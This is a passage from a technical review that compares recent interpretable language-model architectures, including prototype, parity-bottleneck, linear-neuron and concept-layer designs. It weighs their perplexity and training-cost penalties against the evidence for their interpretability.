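Here $w_{k,j}$ is how strongly token j writes to the channel, $Vx_j$ is what it writes, and $\beta_k$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that makes old information fade. If $\beta_k$ is 0.5, and the latest token has a write strength of 0.8 and the one before it 0.4, their weights are 0.4 and 0.1, so the latest token has 80% of their combined weight. Unrelated content written to the same channel gets averaged together, which creates an incentive during training to reserve each channel for one kind of content.

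In the larger of two experiments, the Prototype Transformer had a test perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an attention model in the style of Meta's LLaMA, 26.5 for the state space model Mamba, and 31.5 for DeltaNet, another design without standard attention. All four had the same depth, width and training text. The Prototype Transformer's perplexity was 14% higher than the LLaMA-style model's, a difference of 0.13 nats in cross-entropy loss. It also trained at less than half the speed of the LLaMA-style model in a benchmark with short contexts, so a comparison at equal training time would probably have been less favourable to it. It is faster only when generating from contexts of 32,000 tokens or more.

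Unlike most studies of new architectures, this one measured interpretability on the same models as perplexity. GPT-5.1 looked at the ten sequences that activated each unit most and rated how clearly one theme stood out, how many sequences contained it, and how many unrelated themes there were:

| Units | Separation of main theme (1–10) | Coverage (1–10) | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
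| SAE features of LLaMA, highest variance | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| SAE features of LLaMA, most frequent | 5.52 | 7.47 | 4.68 |
| Attention heads of LLaMA | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Null model | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

The standard deviations in the first row are close to 2, but if GPT-5.1 rated all 384 prototypes and all 48 heads, the 1.5-point gap in the first column is about seven standard errors, so prototypes do look easier to name than attention heads. Prototypes have a smaller lead over SAE features, and none for coverage. A typical prototype is still polysemantic, with an average of nearly four themes in ten sequences. Like those in the SoLU study, the ratings cover only the strongest activations.

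Interventions provide some support. Disrupting one prototype associated with women lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, while disrupting a neutral one had a negligible effect. But Yordanov and colleagues did not rate the units of Mamba, whose perplexity was 10% better, so the study doesn't show whether prototypes are the best choice among designs without attention.

### A cost paid in training tokens

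Some designs can reach a dense model's loss if they train for longer, which takes more computation. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a sparse bottleneck in front of every feedforward layer. The bottleneck rewrites the incoming vector as a sum of 48 features out of 32,768, and the feedforward layer receives only that sum. The model therefore uses these features in its computation, whereas an SAE fitted after training describes activations that the model computes anyway.

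Learned dictionaries of this size take up a lot of memory and slow training down, so the ParityTransformer computes its feature directions instead of storing them. Apart from a first group that lines up with the coordinates of the stream, every direction consists of entries of $+1/\sqrt d$ and $-1/\sqrt d$, where d is the width of the stream. The sign depends on the feature's index in binary. Each coordinate checks a fixed subset of the index's digits and takes the plus sign if it finds an even number of ones. For index 101, a coordinate that checks the first and last digits finds two ones and gets a plus, and one that checks the first two digits finds a single one and gets a minus. With the right choice of subsets, the overlap between any two directions is at most

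$$\frac{2}{\sqrt d} + \frac{1}{d}$$

which is 0.045 for a stream of 2,048 numbers. Mack and colleagues are betting that any nearly orthogonal set of directions will do, because the rest of the network can learn to attach meanings to them.

They trained ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens and looked for dense models with about the same loss:

| Parameters | Loss, Parity / dense | Dense tokens | Token ratio | Time per token | Approximate total cost |
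|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 3.158 / 3.135 | 2.13 billion | 9.4 | 1.47 times | 14 times |
| 1.3 billion | 2.808 / 2.828 | 3.0 billion | 6.7 | 1.22 times | 8 times |

The last column is the product of the previous two and matches the paper's estimate of 8 to 14 times. The paper calls this a "modest interpretability tax", which is fair compared with the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers. But if the ratio held at that scale, a $10 million training run would still cost $80 million to $140 million.

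The token ratio depends on the dense model's learning-rate schedule. The dense model in the second row finished its schedule at 3 billion tokens. Another dense model, stopped partway through a much longer schedule, took 6.82 billion tokens to get within 1% of the target loss. Using that model would have reduced the ratio to 2.9. The higher ratio is fairer because the ParityTransformers also finished their schedules. Neither ratio measures the perplexity gap at equal data, which would require a dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens.

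Most of the interpretability tests used a different version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was trained with extra loss terms to make its features more selective and had a slightly higher loss than the best version. Its loss was 2.842, compared with 2.828 for the dense model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 26.4% and the dense model scored 29.3%.

The bottleneck's features predicted labelled concepts better than two kinds of SAE on the dense model (0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769) but had lower explanation scores (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891). They showed almost no absorption, where a "starts with S" feature fails to activate on "short" and another feature activates in its place. The test may partly explain this result, because it counts a case only if the replacement feature is partly aligned with the direction for the letter. In a dictionary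 of nearly orthogonal directions, a replacement feature might not be aligned, so the test could miss it.

They also counted how many features they had to edit to change the model's answer on three simple tasks, and the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the SAEs on all three. This count somewhat favors the ParityTransformer, because a single edit to it could replace one feature with another, while the same change in an SAE takes two edits, one to switch off the old feature and one to switch on the new. Counting each replacement as two edits would show how much of the advantage remains.

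### Linear neurons with lower perplexity

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reports the clearest case of a simplification that lowered perplexity. He replaced each feedforward layer with a very large pool of neurons that have no activation function. A gating network scores the neurons and switches on only a few for each token. For one group of neurons, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i:\,g_i \neq 0} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}}\left(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z\right)$$

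where z is the input, $g_i$ is the weight the gating network gives to neuron i, and the two w vectors are what the neuron reads and writes. A layer has 16 such groups with eight active neurons in each. In the largest models, that is 128 active neurons out of about 200,000. Once the gates are known, the whole layer multiplies its input by a single matrix, which a reader can analyse with ordinary linear algebra. The layer as a whole is still nonlinear because a different token switches on different neurons.

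Putting an activation function back made the model worse. These are test perplexities for models with 1.2 billion parameters and the same compute budget:

| Neurons | Perplexity | Excess over linear neurons (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18.19 | – |
| With Swish | 20.64 | 0.13 |
| With GeLU | 20.84 | 0.14 |
| With ReLU | 21.09 | 0.15 |

These rows compare the design only with variants of itself, so they show that the activation function was harmful in this layer, but not that linear neurons beat an ordinary transformer by 12%. To compare linear neurons with other designs, Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with five kinds of feedforward layer at four compute budgets. In his charts, linear neurons perform at least competitively with two dense and two mixture-of-experts designs. He chose the training settings on a dense model, so the comparison probably isn't biased toward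 his own layer. He warns that equal computation does not mean equal training time on current chips.

The comparison holds computation fixed and lets the number of parameters grow, so it doesn't refute the argument about restricted models, but it does show why that argument matters less in practice. Because so few neurons run, the model can have a far larger pool of them for the same computation. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, too, monosemantic neurons stopped hurting performance once there were enough neurons.

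It is much less certain whether the larger pool is easier to understand. The interpretability study used a separate four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug used the list of gate values at each token to represent the layer's computation and searched other stories for tokens with similar lists. The nearest neighbours of "dog" included cats, kittens and a mouse, and those of the name "Max" included other names. The nearest neighbours of "wore" were distant and had no apparent connection. Some of the closest matches have a distance of almost zero, probably because the stories open with the same words and the model had computed exactly the same thing.

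He then swapped fingerprints between sentences such as "The turtle was" and a matching sentence about another noun, to see whether the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. The effects were moderate, and stronger at the noun than at the last word, so the gates carry some factual information. But none of these tests included a baseline architecture. The activations of an ordinary feedforward layer might form similar clusters of names and pronouns, and even an untrained layer would give the same word similar activations. The perplexity and interpretability results therefore support different claims about different models, and neither shows that a linear-neuron model is more interpretable than a dense one at equal compute.

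### Costs that change with scale

The boldest claim comes from a company. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that its interpretable design has only a small, fixed cost and that its models become more interpretable as they grow. The design adds a concept layer between the last transformer block and the output matrix. It writes the final vector as a sum of three parts:

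$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, combines directions for known concepts from a library of more than 33,000, which the company's own software labelled in the training text. The second, $\hat u$, combines unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two leave out. Because the output matrix is linear, each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. A reader can see which concepts raised a word's score, but how the earlier layers arrived at those concepts is as obscure as in any other transformer.

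Guide Labs trained two kinds of model with and without the concept layer at four compute budgets each. One kind predicts the next token. The other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. For each family it fitted a curve $L^* = aC^{\alpha}$, where C is training compute and $L^*$ the best loss at that budget. It also fitted a surface over all the runs:

$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha'}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

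P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and $L_\infty$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

| Family | Exponent of loss in compute | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

The "fixed" offset is a shift in these exponents, not a fixed number of nats. An exponent of −0.070 instead of −0.060 means the ratio of the two losses falls by 2.3% with every tenfold increase in compute. The gap in loss would then shrink and eventually reverse in favor of the model with concepts. At the limit, the next-token model with concepts would be 0.66 nats better than the one without, or about half the perplexity, and nothing in the design explains such an advantage.

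The company says the curve looks steeper than it should because its concept library is the same size at every scale. The concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one, which handicaps the smallest models. The data are compatible with a cost that shrinks as the library's share of the model falls, but the fitted limits do not reliably show how small that cost gets.

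A test at larger scale supports the same conclusion. The surface fitted to the small diffusion models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, the company's main model, which used about 246 times as much compute as the largest of them. The actual loss was 2.72. An error of 0.11 nats is reasonable for such a large extrapolation, and a straight-line fit missed by 0.47. But it amounts to 12% in perplexity, about twice the increase reported for Kronecker mixing, so the surface can't establish whether the concept layer raises an 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity by 2% or 10%. Training the same model without the layer would measure the increase directly.

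The claim about interpretability rests on four measures, and all of them improved with compute. Two are less informative than they sound. How well the model detects labelled concepts, and how independent the known and discovered parts are, are both terms in the training loss, so one would expect them to improve with training just as the prediction of text does. A third is the share of each prediction that passes through concepts:

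$$\text{contribution} = \frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

$W_y$ is the row of the output matrix for token y. The score is 0.9 whether the known, discovered and residual parts contribute 4, 0.5 and 0.5 to a logit or 0.5, 4 and 0.5, although in the second case most of the logit comes from concepts without names. Reporting the known part separately would therefore be more useful. Steerling scored 0.876, below the predicted 0.919.

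The fourth measure is the best evidence. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a known concept's direction favours most match the concept's label. Training doesn't directly reward high ratings, yet they rose with compute, and Steerling scored 3.77 against a predicted 3.87. The fitted trends are loose, explaining between 50% and 73% of the variation in the four measures.

Even if all four trends hold, they don't settle whether interpretability raises perplexity. A larger model of one design can have a lower loss and better concept scores than a smaller one, yet still have a higher loss than an ordinary model with the same compute. The company's interpretability measures require a concept layer, so they can't show how much more interpretable Steerling is than a model without one. Steerling reportedly comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models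 that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, but those models differ in training data as well as design. The company made these measurements of its own product, using its own concept library as the standard. Blinded ratings by outsiders of both Steerling and a matched model without the concept layer would be stronger evidence.

### Which costs can be compared

| Design | Baseline | Held equal | Cost | Interpretability compared with the baseline? |
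|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Stream, Kronecker | Same split stream, dense mixing | Training data | 6% perplexity | Partly, and mostly for other mixing |
| Prototype Transformer | LLaMA-style attention | Data, depth and width | 14% perplexity | Yes, on the same models |
| ParityTransformer | Dense transformer | Loss, roughly | 8 to 14 times the training cost | Yes, on a version with slightly higher loss |
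| Linear neurons | Same layer with activation functions | Compute | 12% to 14% lower perplexity | No |
| Steerling's design | Same model without concept layer | Compute | Shift in scaling exponents | No |

The perplexities can't be ranked across studies. The Dual-Stream models score about 12, but with a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens on school texts, while the Prototype Transformer scores 29.5 with a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens on web pages. Steerling's loss is an estimate of an upper bound, as is usual for diffusion models, so it shouldn't be compared with a next-token model's loss.

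Relative increases in perplexity are somewhat easier to compare. The 6% for Kronecker mixing and the 14% for prototypes both come from small models trained on the same text as their baselines. Measured against a single-stream model, however, the Dual-Stream design's increase is roughly 16%, so its apparent advantage comes mostly from the choice of baseline. The self-ablating transformers of the previous section fall in the same range, at 13% to 22%. These gaps are also measured per token, and longer tokens cover more text, so differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little.

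The ParityTransformer can be compared with the weight-sparse models because both papers measure how much more training a sparse model needs to match a dense one. The ParityTransformer needs far less. It may also be less interpretable, since its features have passed tests of editing and concept prediction while the weight-sparse models have circuits small enough to draw, but nobody has run the same test on both.

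SoLU's near-equal loss and MoE-X's mixed results against a standard mixture-of-experts model cast doubt on any claim that interpretable architectures must have worse perplexity, though the interpretability evidence for both has weaknesses. Of the recent designs, the linear-neuron model has the most promising perplexity but the least comparative evidence of interpretability. A modest experiment could provide the missing comparison by training it and a dense model with the same compute on the same text, then having blinded judges rate neurons from both.
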